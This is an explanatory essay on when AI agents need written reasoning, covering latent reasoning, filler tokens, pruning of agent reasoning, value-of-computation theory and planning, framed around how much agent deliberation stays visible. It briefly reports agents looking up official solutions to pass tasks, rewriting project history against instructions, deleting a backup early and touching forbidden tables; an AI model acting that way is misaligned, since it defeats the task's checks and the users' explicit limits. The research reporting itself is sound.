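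The Gemini results are less certain than the others, and without them the table would show much slower progress. Users can't turn off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, so Greenblatt wrote the beginning of its reply and sent the request through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. If any reasoning came back, the answer counted as wrong. The model could sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text. Greenblatt put the chance that this had seriously inflated the scores at slightly under 10%, partly because hidden reasoning should have let the model answer the four-step questions. The unusual set-up may also have lowered the model's scores.

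Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, got very different results by using invented facts, which no model could have seen before. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models knew both facts and could usually connect them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance, even though their training had also included 450 similar chains with the direct answers.

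One possible explanation is that a network can't use the second fact if it stores that fact in earlier layers than the first. Balesni and colleagues tested this by making Llama 3 store the facts in the right order, and the model still failed.

The models did connect invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also often connect an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that someone called Kevin likes Python best, a model could often say immediately who created Kevin's favourite language. Models may learn to use real facts flexibly because those facts appear in so many contexts, whereas each invented fact appeared only in a few dozen standard phrasings.

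These were small or older models, so their failures don't show what a model from 2026 would do. But the contrast suggests that whether a model can answer directly depends on how it acquired each fact. An agent might immediately connect two things it has just read about a customer table, yet fail to connect a privacy rule with a technical detail if it learned them separately during training. Writing out its reasoning would help it connect them.

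In *Omanic* (2026), whose questions use real facts, models that could answer every part of a chained question separately still got only about 60% of the full questions right when they answered directly. Training a model on similar questions reduced its uncertainty about its answers more than a chain of thought did for the untrained model. This is consistent with practice replacing some written reasoning, though lower uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

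### Extra room without extra words

In testing Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt followed each question with the numbers from 1 to 300, which had nothing to do with the answer. Researchers call text like this filler tokens. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% instead of 60% on two-step questions and 18% instead of 34% on three-step ones, and Opus 4 scored 17% instead of 31% on two-step questions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

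Counting to 300 after a question can help a model name a chemical element. A transformer does some computing for every token in its context, so the extra tokens give it more places to work on the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside DeepSeek V3 as it recalled and added two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with ten dots between the question and the answer. They found the first number in the network's activity at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

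Brauer and colleagues also copied the activity at the dots from one question into another. This made the model much more likely to give the first question's answer, so it was using what it had computed at the dots. The dots let the network do more computation in parallel, but they don't add layers.

The size of the benefit varies a lot. Dots or other filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on short chains of equations from 31% to 61%. Kimi K2.5, which its developer did train to reason, went from 31% to 46% on the same task with its reasoning suppressed. In the tests by Baherwani and colleagues, counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 11 percentage points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplying four-digit numbers, but had no significant effect on GLM-5. Claude Opus 4.6's apparent gain of 30 points on the arithmetic arose mainly because the researchers had to discard the many outputs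 in which it had reasoned.

Filler can also lower accuracy. When the researchers added animal names, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy fell from 91% to zero because the model stopped giving short answers. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, filler slightly improved the score even when the researchers blocked the filler from drawing on the question. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than extra work on the problem.

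An experiment in 2023 found that filler didn't help a commercial model. Later models do benefit from filler, though no one trained them to, which suggests that developers are getting more out of each pass as a side effect of other improvements. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen this ability in Qwen3-235B and failed. The ability makes it less clear what it means for an agent to act immediately. By turn 90 of the database job, the context is full of logs and lists of tables, and some of that text might help the model as the dots helped DeepSeek V3.

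The same tests show a much steeper rise than anything on Epoch's index. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got 23% of the arithmetic problems and 33% of the multiplications right when answering directly without filler. GPT-5.5, released four months later, got 99.8% and 98.5%. These scores may not be accurate, because OpenAI doesn't let users write the start of the model's answer, so the researchers couldn't force either model to answer directly. They warn against using their results to rank models.

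Scores also depend on the prompt. Qwen3.5-397B got none of the multiplications right when the prompt contained only the question, but 91% right when it also included ten example questions with their answers. The examples contained no working, so they can't have taught the model much about multiplication, but they showed it what kind of answer to give. A low score on a test like this may mean only that nobody has found the right prompt yet.

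### Better reflexes and harder work

Models can do more without written reasoning than they could a few years ago, though no single estimate of how fast they are improving deserves much trust. This improvement doesn't show that they are catching up with what they can do when they reason, because performance with reasoning could be improving faster.

Suppose that Epoch's two trends continue and, generously, that the slower one measures direct answers. The slower line would reach GPT-5's score of 150 around the middle of 2027. In less than two years, models would have become able to do without reasoning what the best models could barely do in August 2025. But the reasoning line would by then be at about 176, and the best models would still have to reason to do work that is 26 points harder.

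For an agent that does the same kind of migration every year, better single-pass performance is still enough to support the objection. But if an agent always gets the hardest work it can manage, its need for deliberation shrinks only if its direct answers catch up with those it reaches by reasoning. The pairs of models from 2025 show a fairly steady gap between the two. The GPT-5.5 pair shows a wider one, though this pair may be weaker evidence. These gaps are hard to interpret because a point on the index isn't a fixed amount of difficulty, and they might look different on another scale.

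Direct answers do catch up with reasoned ones on tasks where there is a limit to how well they can be done. Most leading models can already count the variables in a short piece of code almost perfectly without reasoning, so reasoning can add very little. Copying a batch of records correctly has such a limit too, and a 200-turn job probably contains many turns like that.

Some important decisions may also stay equally hard as the rest of the agent's task gets harder. Deciding whether it is safe to delete an old database takes about the same thought however many databases the agent is moving. Answers given without reasoning could eventually be good enough for a decision like this, even if reasoning's advantage keeps growing on other tasks. But the strict tests of direct answering have mostly used sums and trivia, such as naming element 86, where there is one right answer and it is clear what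 to look for. Doing well on these tests doesn't show that a model would notice, without reasoning, that the database has no backup.

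## When agents reason during long tasks

Tests on single questions also leave out the earlier reasoning that an agent can draw on during a long task. If the database agent copies a table at turn 90 without writing any new reasoning, a single pass may have been enough to choose that action, or the agent may be following the plan it wrote at turn 3. If it is following the plan, the action provides very little evidence that explicit deliberation is unnecessary.

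### Removing reasoning one turn at a time

Cheng and colleagues, who train agents to choose at each turn whether to reason, tested how long reasoning stays useful. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and deleted all the reasoning after a certain turn while leaving the actions and observations in place. Then they had the model choose each later action again, four times, and counted how often it picked the original one. Some reasoning helped only with the next action, and some kept supporting actions for several turns.

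Generating every action again is slow, so their training method, called RACE, uses a cheaper measure. If an action *a* consists of *M* tokens and *h* is the context before it, the measure is

ℓ(*a* | *h*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ log π(*a*ₘ | *h*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ₋₁)

This is the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the action. It falls when a deletion makes the action less likely, and small falls mostly went with the model still choosing the same action when it had to generate it again. RACE uses the measure to work through a finished run:

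1. Leave the reasoning at turn 1 alone and start at turn 2.
2. Delete the reasoning at this turn, and recalculate ℓ for the action at this turn and for every later action.
3. If none of these values falls by more than 0.001, make the deletion permanent. Otherwise, put the reasoning back.
4. Move to the next turn and repeat until the end of the run.

A deletion that causes a fall of 0.001 would lower a token's probability from 90% to 89.9%. Each test compares the run with its latest version, not the original, so these small falls can add up, but to no more than about 3% over 30 turns.

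RACE aims to keep the smallest set of reasoning steps that supports the whole run, but going through the turns in order doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the agent's note at turn 3 covers both date formats and currencies, and the agent repeats the point about dates at turn 5 and the point about currencies at turn 8. RACE can delete the note at turn 3 because the later notes still cover everything, but it then has to keep both of them, when the note at turn 3 alone would have been enough.

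Cheng and colleagues used the shortened runs in two stages of training. They first took successful runs by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removed the unneeded reasoning, and trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate what was left. They then let Qwen3.5-9B attempt tasks on its own and rewarded success. In its successful runs, they didn't reinforce reasoning that RACE had marked as removable, and they trained the model to end its reasoning immediately at those turns.

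### How much reasoning the trained agent kept

They tested the agent on simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop), everyday jobs across nine apps (AppWorld) and questions that require searching for facts (DeepSearch). The ordinary training in the table has the same two stages but doesn't remove any reasoning.

| Test | Turns without fresh reasoning | Success with RACE | Success with ordinary training | Reasoning tokens saved |
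|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 70% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 32% |
| WebShop | 56% | 53.4% | 52.0% | 80% |
| AppWorld | 52% | 65.1% | 65.3% | 46% |
| DeepSearch | 6% | 35.0% | 35.8% | 62% |

On three of the four tests, the agent took more than half its turns without writing any new reasoning and did about as well as the agent with ordinary training. On DeepSearch, it still reasoned at nearly every turn and saved tokens mostly by reasoning more briefly. Perhaps a search result changes what the agent should do next more often than a successful click in an online shop does.

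The second stage greatly changed how the agent distributed its reasoning, mainly because training also used the marks on removable reasoning. Rewarding success alone raised the agent's reasoning on ScienceWorld from 1,966 to 2,573 tokens per run, but using the marks as well lowered it to 1,403. After the imitation stage, the agent skipped reasoning at only 37% of turns on ScienceWorld and 8% on AppWorld. As it learned to skip more turns, its average reasoning at the remaining ones grew from 132 to 273 tokens on ScienceWorld and from 273 to 302 on AppWorld. On ScienceWorld, these averages imply that a typical run went from about fifteen short pieces of reasoning to about five longer ones.

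The average may have risen because the agent learned to think harder at the turns that mattered, but it would also rise if the agent only stopped writing its shortest pieces of reasoning. On WebShop and DeepSearch, the remaining pieces got shorter.

Even after RACE's cuts, the model reasoned more than ScienceWorld required. In one variant, training still pushed the model to stop reasoning at turns where it could be removed, but again reinforced all the reasoning in successful runs. On ScienceWorld, this variant averaged 609 reasoning tokens per run instead of 1,403, and its success rate was still 73%. But on WebShop, it cut reasoning from 535 tokens to 124, and success fell from 53% to 46%, so some of the reasoning that RACE kept there was probably useful.

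Agents can also skip reasoning without this kind of training. Cheng and colleagues noticed that several leading models sometimes acted without writing any reasoning. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that GPT-6 Astra, when solving single problems in maths, science and coding, works out elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones.

### The turns that kept their reasoning

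In one ScienceWorld example, the agent had to make violet paint. It reasoned that it needed red and blue, and tried to pick up the red paint. The simulation returned a message that the agent couldn't pick up a liquid. The agent reasoned briefly about this and poured the red paint into a cup instead. It then added the blue, mixed them and finished the task without writing any more reasoning.

In the WebShop example, the agent was looking for a tray of individually wrapped chocolates. It reasoned about what to search for, then opened a product and read the description without further reasoning. When the description didn't mention the wrapping, it wrote a short note and checked the list of features. It found the wrapping listed there, then went back and bought the chocolates.

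The AppWorld agent had to email a birth certificate to the user's husband. It wrote reasoning at the start, when it had found the file and needed the husband's address, and when it drafted the email. It wrote none when it logged into the apps, searched for the file or sent the message. In the DeepSearch example, the agent reasoned when it broke a question about two film directors into parts, when it moved on to their birth dates, and when it compared the dates.

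In these examples, the agents mostly reasoned when they made a plan, when something went wrong or was missing, and when they moved between parts of the task. Moulton's surgeons slowed down at similar points. If the agent moving the database followed this pattern, it would reason at turn 60, when it finds 4,000 records that fit nowhere. However, the examples were hand-picked and may not be typical. The DeepSearch agent skipped reasoning at two of the five turns in its example, compared with 6% of turns overall.

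The purchase and the email are the closest examples here to deleting the old database at turn 195, because the agent can't easily undo them. It took both steps without fresh reasoning, although it had just reasoned about the email's recipient and attachment. For the chocolates, it went from reading the feature list to buying in two turns and never wrote down that the product met all the requirements. The purchase was the right decision, but the lack of reasoning suggests that an agent trained this way may treat an irreversible step as routine if it follows naturally from the steps before.

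### What skipped turns depend on

RACE never tests whether the agent could skip reasoning at turn 1. Later turns without fresh reasoning can draw on that first plan and on any other reasoning RACE kept. So the 70% figure for ScienceWorld supports the weak version of the objection, that most turns need no fresh reasoning. It doesn't show that the agent could do 70% of the work, or any whole task, without deliberating.

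The method also checks only whether the actions from successful runs remain likely, so it can't detect when more reasoning at some turn would have led to a better action. And since no run could last more than 30 turns, the results don't show how long a plan stays useful in a 200-turn task.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, measured more directly how much agents depend on their earlier reasoning. At points partway through runs of Kimi-K3, a much larger open model, they had it produce its next turn 16 times with the reasoning from all previous turns and 16 times with that reasoning deleted. The mix of actions changed detectably at 25% of turns on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing bugs in real software, and at 38% on MCP-Atlas, which requires them to use many unfamiliar tools. These figures may understate the dependence, since 16 attempts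 can miss small changes and the model could replace some of the lost reasoning by writing more.

Much of the old reasoning was redundant. When Zeng and colleagues deleted only what another model had marked as repetition or padding, the next action changed at 3% of turns on SWE-bench Verified and 10.5% on MCP-Atlas. Chance alone would produce apparent changes at about 5% of turns. The agent seems to keep a fairly small amount of content from earlier turns and restate it many times.

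The first turn may be an exception. On MCP-Atlas, deleting the marked text right after turn 1 lowered the success rate from 75% to 66%, and no failed task became a success. Deleting it after turn 2 or turn 3 did no clear harm. Perhaps restating the task in its own words helps the agent understand it before acting. RACE leaves the first turn alone, which probably preserved some of the most useful reasoning in the run.

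Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whole tasks without deliberation. Kimi-K3 wrote its reasoning as usual at each turn, but the researchers deleted it and had the model choose its action again without it. The success rates fell, but not to anywhere near zero:

| Reasoning deleted as the agent worked | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 65% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62% |
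| All of it | 73% | 56% |

Kimi-K3 solved 73% of these tasks with all its reasoning deleted, which is good evidence for the middle version of the objection, that an agent can do some whole tasks by reflex. Two things weaken this evidence. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified may have been unusually familiar to the model, since it often wrote out what it remembered as a project's original fix. It may also have reasoned in the text that the researchers didn't delete. When they turned reasoning off with the model's own setting, it wrote about 12 times as much in its visible replies and commands on two of their tests as it did with low reasoning effort.

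### Choosing when to write

In *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that can skip written reasoning even at the first turn. At each turn, it either writes out its reasoning or takes four latent steps, passing internal states forward instead of words. The researchers first trained it to take the same actions after latent steps as it had taken after written reasoning. They then rewarded it for using latent steps in runs that succeeded and penalised it for using them in runs that failed.

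On questions that required searching for facts, the 7-billion-parameter agent wrote out its reasoning at between 25% and 56% of first turns, depending on the question set. At the second turn, the share was between 5% and 25% on five of the six sets, which fits the idea that written reasoning is most useful for making the plan. On the sixth set, Bamboogle, the share rose from 25% to 61%, so the agent sometimes needed to write more after seeing some results.

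The low shares at the first turn are more interesting for the objection. On five of the six sets, the agent made most of its opening plans without words. Doing so cost it little accuracy:

| Reasoning | Search questions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Written at every turn | 42.7% | 86.1% |
| Latent at every turn | 40.5% | 88.8% |
| Agent chooses | 41.7% | 89.2% |

Four latent steps are more than a single pass, but the extra steps added only a point or two. With one latent step at a time, the agent that could choose scored 40.6% on search and 87.4% on tool use. The gains on tool use may come partly from the additional training. The tasks were also short, with at most six turns for each search question. Planning to look up two birth dates is much easier than planning to move a database, so these results are weak evidence of whether an agent could plan a long job this way.

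In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) studied somewhat longer tasks. They varied how often a 70-billion-parameter model wrote a plan while it played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, or explored a network of points it could only partly see. In both tasks, the model did best when it planned every few steps. In the network, it turned back most often when it planned at every step. Plans vary from one attempt to the next, and an agent that keeps replacing its plan may never follow one long enough to benefit.

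Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, since it tended to plan always or never. A smaller model did better after training, first on examples with plans at varying intervals and then by playing the game. It slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model while using 85% fewer tokens. When the researchers increased the penalty for each token of planning, the smaller model planned less and played nearly as well. They take this as a sign that it had begun to internalise its planning.

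If so, it had internalised only the planning it could already do. The trained agent never collected diamonds, the hardest goal in the game, when it made its own plans, but it succeeded when a person wrote them. It could carry out a better plan than any it came up with, so better deliberation would still have helped it.

Pausing to think during a run can help too, especially when an agent has complicated rules to follow. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which only lets the model write down its thoughts between actions. On simulated airline customer service tasks, the success rate rose from 37% to 57% when the model had both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about requests. The examples account for much of that gain. In a simulated shop with simpler rules, the tool raised success from 78% to 81% without examples. Anthropic found no improvement on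 simple instructions or on tasks that needed only one action.

Turn 140 of the database job, where the agent could switch off the privacy controls, resembles the airline's rules more than it does a simple instruction. But a space to think isn't always enough. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a similar tool without further training, its success rate fell on three of their four tests. Anthropic itself now recommends using its models' built-in reasoning instead of the tool in most cases.

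### When more reasoning makes agents worse

If reasoning sometimes harms agents, developers have a reason besides cost to cut it. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) described a failure in early reasoning models, which kept relying on their predictions instead of acting and checking the result. An agent might generate thousands of tokens predicting how the new database will treat an odd date when it could load one record and see.

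*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that higher reasoning effort improved the teamwork scores of five of six models but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Some tasks contained a problem that wasn't anyone's job but that an agent could find by reading the team's shared files. On the tasks of this kind that Kimi K3.1 Pro could do alone at both settings, it passed 52% of runs at the default effort and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote more but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89, because it concentrated on its own assignment and read fewer shared files. Similarly, an agent that thinks hard about where to put the 4,000 stray records might never open the folder where a colleague has explained what they are.

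*CLASHarness* (2026) reports a similar split among ten models that operate a computer. Higher reasoning effort helped five, made no significant difference to four and hurt one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate fell from 13.5% to 3%. It got stuck in repetitive reasoning and usually ran out of its 20 steps. Across the ten models, those that wrote more reasoning did worse. This is more likely because weaker models write more when they struggle than because reasoning is generally harmful, since raising the effort of any one model usually helped or did nothing.

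Zeng and colleagues found that raising Kimi-K3's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average success rate from 70% to 78%, but going from high to maximum brought no measurable improvement. Of the extra tokens used at maximum effort, 81% went to tasks whose outcome didn't change. The same model at the same setting also wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one agent program as in another. A fall in how much agents reason could therefore come from better software, with no change in what a single pass can do.

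Too little reasoning also causes problems. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found both failures in the same agent. Too much reasoning was associated with delays and exhausted token limits, and too little with wrong or incomplete answers. Turning reasoning off may not even save money. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) looked at tasks that GPT-5.6-luna could solve at every setting. With reasoning off, the agent called the model an average of 21.5 times per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and the whole run cost more than four times as much. The agent replaced reasoning with trial and error, which works when mistakes are easy to reverse.

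Sun and colleagues also found tasks that models solved at lower effort and failed at higher effort. On a test of work in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6-sol failed eight tasks at its highest effort setting that it solved at its second-highest, and solved five that it failed at the lower setting. This is weak evidence that higher effort hurts performance, because each task ran only once per setting, and repeated runs on another test showed such reversals about as often as chance would.

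The changes in how the agents worked are clearer. On a set of software tasks, GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official solution in the project's history in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest setting fell from 77% to 59%, so some of the apparent benefit of deeper reasoning had come from finding the answer. More checking didn't always prevent mistakes. GLM-5.2 passed one task at lower effort, but at maximum effort it checked its work more and still rewrote the project's history, removing a record it was supposed to preserve.

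Agents would avoid many of these problems if they could tell in advance how much reasoning a task needs. When Sun and colleagues let models pick their own effort level from the task description, the models' picks did not consistently beat random choices. So the objection's second premise, that agents deliberate only where it is worthwhile, describes developers' goal more accurately than it describes current agents. The agents that Cheng, Jung and Paglieri trained chose more sensibly, but they had practised on similar tasks with a clear signal of success.

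A simple rule did better than the models' own choices. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if the result failed a check. The rule matched or beat constant maximum effort for every model on every test, but it works only when the check is reliable and the task can be repeated. Both are true when the database agent copies a batch of records, so it could safely act first and think only if the copy fails. The agent can't retry the deletion at turn 195, because the old database is already gone by the time a check shows the mistake.

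## Which decisions will still need deliberation

Better single-pass competence makes an agent's mistakes rarer but doesn't reduce the harm done by those that remain. Whether a decision will still need deliberation therefore depends on its stakes as well as on how good a single pass can become.

### What thinking is worth

The value of computation comes from a theory of when to think that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation *c* as

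VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max over *a*′ of E[*U*(*a*′) | *b*′] − max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*) | *b*]] − cost(*c*)

Here *b* is what the agent believes now, *b*′ is what it will believe after the computation, and *U*(*a*) is how well things turn out if it takes action *a*. The formula compares the action that will look best after the computation with the one that looks best now. The outer E averages over the conclusions the agent might reach.

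So thinking has value only if it might change the action. If the database agent would delete the old copy whatever its review found, the review wastes money. The formula also uses the agent's own beliefs, which can be wrong. An agent that is certain a backup exists will see no value in checking, even if agents in its position are wrong 2% of the time.

Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time when it acts directly and 99.5% of the time when it thinks first, and that thinking carries a penalty of 2 units. The first two rows of the table show how much the value of thinking first depends on the penalty for an error. In the last two rows, the agent's accuracy when it acts directly has risen to 99.49%.

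| Cost of an error | Right by reflex | Right after thinking | Benefit of thinking | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98% | 99.5% | 150 | 148 |
| 10 | 98% | 99.5% | 0.15 | −1.85 |
| 10,000 | 99.49% | 99.5% | 1 | −1 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.49% | 99.5% | 100 | 98 |

The value of deliberation depends on how much better it performs than a single pass, multiplied by the stakes. Improving the single pass reduces that value only if it narrows the gap. If deliberation had meanwhile improved to 99.9%, it would be worth 41 units in the third row, and the agent should still deliberate.

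*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves a limit on how much thinking a decision can justify. On average, the best policy takes no more steps of thinking than the value of knowing the right answer for certain, divided by the value lost by taking each step. Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time and each step loses 2 units of value. If an error loses 10,000 units, certainty is worth 200, so the agent should average at most 100 steps. If an error loses 10 units, the limit is a tenth of a step, so the agent should act without deliberating.

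They also show that an agent will often stop too early if it asks only whether one more step is worth taking. Before turn 195, one odd result might not be enough to call off the deletion, while two would be. If the agent considers the checks one at a time, neither seems worth running. The definition of the value of computation in *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this mistake by including the benefit of later thinking. But *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, so any real agent needs a rule of thumb for when to think, and that rule will sometimes be wrong.

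De Sabbata and colleagues trained small Llama models with a reward based on Russell and Wefald's formula. The reward increased when reasoning made the correct answer more likely, with a penalty for each token. The 8-billion-parameter model used 146 tokens per question and was about as accurate as a version rewarded only for correct answers, which used 215. The models trained with the token penalty also varied the length of their reasoning more with the difficulty of the question.

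However, their reward counts every mistake equally, so it can teach a model to recognise when reasoning would help but not when a mistake would do serious damage. To train an agent to think before turn 195 in this way, a developer would have to decide how heavily to penalise losing the database. The most useful step there may also be to check the backup rather than reason further. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same weighing of benefits and drawbacks to agents that operate a computer, and includes gathering evidence and checking results among the options.

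### Habit and planning in animals

Animals also have to divide their decisions between quick responses and planning. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explain how a brain might do this with two systems. One plans by looking ahead at the possible actions and their outcomes. The other, the habit system, stores a single number for each action, which is how much reward it tends to bring in the long run, and doesn't record what the reward is.

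Experiments on rats can distinguish the two. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then go to a food tray for a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill of them, and see whether it still presses the lever. After moderate training, rats press much less, as they would if they were thinking of the pellet. After extensive training, they keep pressing about as much.

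Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on either planning or habit, depending on which is less uncertain. Planning makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact about the task immediately changes the estimates for all the actions that lead up to it. But each step of looking ahead adds some error. Habit uses stored values, which avoid this error but take much longer to become accurate. On this account, habit takes over mainly because practice has made it more reliable, rather than because it saves effort.

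Practice doesn't always produce habits. Rats that could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another still adjusted to a change in the food after extensive training. In the simulations, this happens because experience is spread over more actions, so the stored values stay uncertain. Weaker evidence suggests that planning also continues to control the last action before the reward, since that action takes little looking ahead. An agent that does many kinds of work is more like the rats with two foods, although it can have far more practice.

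The comparison fails when the goal changes. A rat's stored number doesn't change just because the rat is no longer hungry, whereas a language model's single pass takes in the whole context. If the company writes at turn 150 that it wants to keep the old database after all, the agent might respond correctly at turn 195 without any deliberation, but it might also overlook the message.

### How errors add up

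Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for how long a task an agent can finish. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of getting *H* steps right in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *H* times. The length at which its chance of success falls to *s* is therefore

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps, and raising that rate to 99.9% extends this to 693 steps. These figures assume that errors are independent, all steps are equally hard and the agent never repairs a mistake.

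Under these assumptions, thinking can be worthwhile even at routine turns. Suppose it raises accuracy from 99% to 99.9% at each of 200 turns. The chance of a flawless job then rises from 13% to 82%. If the job is worth 10,000 units only if it is flawless, and thinking costs 2 units a turn, the agent spends 400 units to gain about 6,800. But if the agent can notice and fix each mistake for 10 units, thinking saves only 0.09 units a turn, less than the 2 it costs. The case for deliberating at routine turns therefore depends heavily on whether mistakes would go unrepaired.

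Better single-pass performance on routine turns can also make deliberation on the hard ones more valuable. Suppose that deliberating raises accuracy on one hard turn from 90% to 95%, and that any mistake still ruins the job. If the other 199 turns are each 99% reliable, deliberating on the hard turn is worth about 68 units, because the job will probably fail anyway. If they are each 99.9% reliable, it is worth about 410. So even if the objection's third premise is true and fewer decisions deserve deliberation, deliberating on each of them may become more valuable.

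Real agents don't have a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as one word came up per turn, a task that takes no planning. Without written reasoning, most of the models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Mistakes led to further mistakes. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models became less accurate at turn 100, and using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

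Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't repeat the pattern of errors, even when all the earlier totals were wrong. The cause may be their training rather than the reasoning itself, since reinforcement learning might have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the context. Models without that training still repeated the errors when they wrote out their steps, and deleting old turns from the context helped models that didn't reason. A developer might therefore be able to fix this weakness without making the agent deliberate.

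Reasoning helped much more when models had to add up many words in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list that each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could total no more than six words. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Newer models may do better without reasoning, since a network could in theory add the numbers in parallel.

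In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied where agents fail as more realistic tasks get longer. They added subtasks to jobs involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success usually held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply, whereas a constant error rate would produce a smoother decline. The drop came after fewer added subtasks on web tasks than on database tasks.

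A language model sorted the failures by cause, and in a sample of 40 its labels mostly agreed with a person's. Many of the failures came from bad planning, especially in dividing a task into parts, and from forgotten information. In one database example, the agent deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data. In another, the user says never to touch the payments tables, and much later the agent proposes a change to them, although the instruction is still in its context. Wang, Bai and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will solve these problems. But the models they tested are over a year old, and they didn't test whether more deliberation would have helped.

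### Reasoning that doesn't look ahead

An agent can reason at every step and still plan badly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning tends to pick whatever looks best at the next step, even if it leads to a dead end. They tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links in a network of facts, where a correct route always exists. Some of the first links looked promising but led to poor results later.

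Their own method, FLARE, simulates several routes up to three steps ahead and scores each route as a whole. It uses those scores to choose the next step, takes only that step, and then plans again. They compared it with choosing one step at a time, with a simpler form of lookahead, and with beam search, which keeps several partial routes open but still ranks them by how good each step looks.

| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
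|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

When the researchers forced a correct first step, the strategies did equally well, so the benefit of looking ahead came mostly from one early decision. Similarly, the value of deliberation in the database job may come from a few turns.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that a policy that scores only the next step can do arbitrarily badly, and that looking one step ahead solves some tasks on which every such policy fails. The proofs don't cover all written reasoning, since an agent can write about what would happen three steps later. They show that an agent needs to consider consequences, though it may not need a separate search program to do so.

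Their results in a simulated household support this. Ordinary step-by-step prompting succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE. As the objection would predict, training had apparently replaced most of what FLARE's explicit search contributed, but this agent still wrote out its reasoning.

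### Deciding what to work on

On a long job, an agent also has to decide which results to trust, what to try next and when to stop. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent at Meta that reasons about these choices separately. Workers do the task itself, and a controller directs them. The controller works in four stages:

1. It updates a short summary of what the workers have achieved.
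2. It lists things they could do next.
3. It weighs these options against the remaining budget.
4. It writes the workers' instructions and picks the earlier results they should see.

The comparison agent had the same kind of workers but chose each move in a single model call, after rereading the whole history. Each agent could make the same number of model calls, including those used to direct the work.

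The agent with the separate controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models and four tests. On a test of rebuilding programs from their documentation, the controller raised GPT-5.5's score from 63.7% to 71.5% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.3% to 67.2%. With a third of the budget, however, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% without it, probably because directing the work used up calls that the workers needed.

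Some of the improvement may have come from persistence. On the program test with GPT-5.5, the comparison agent stopped after using about 18% of its allowed calls, while the agent with the controller used nearly all of them. The two designs also differ in how they summarise the work and use memory, so Dahal and colleagues can't say how much the separate reasoning contributed.

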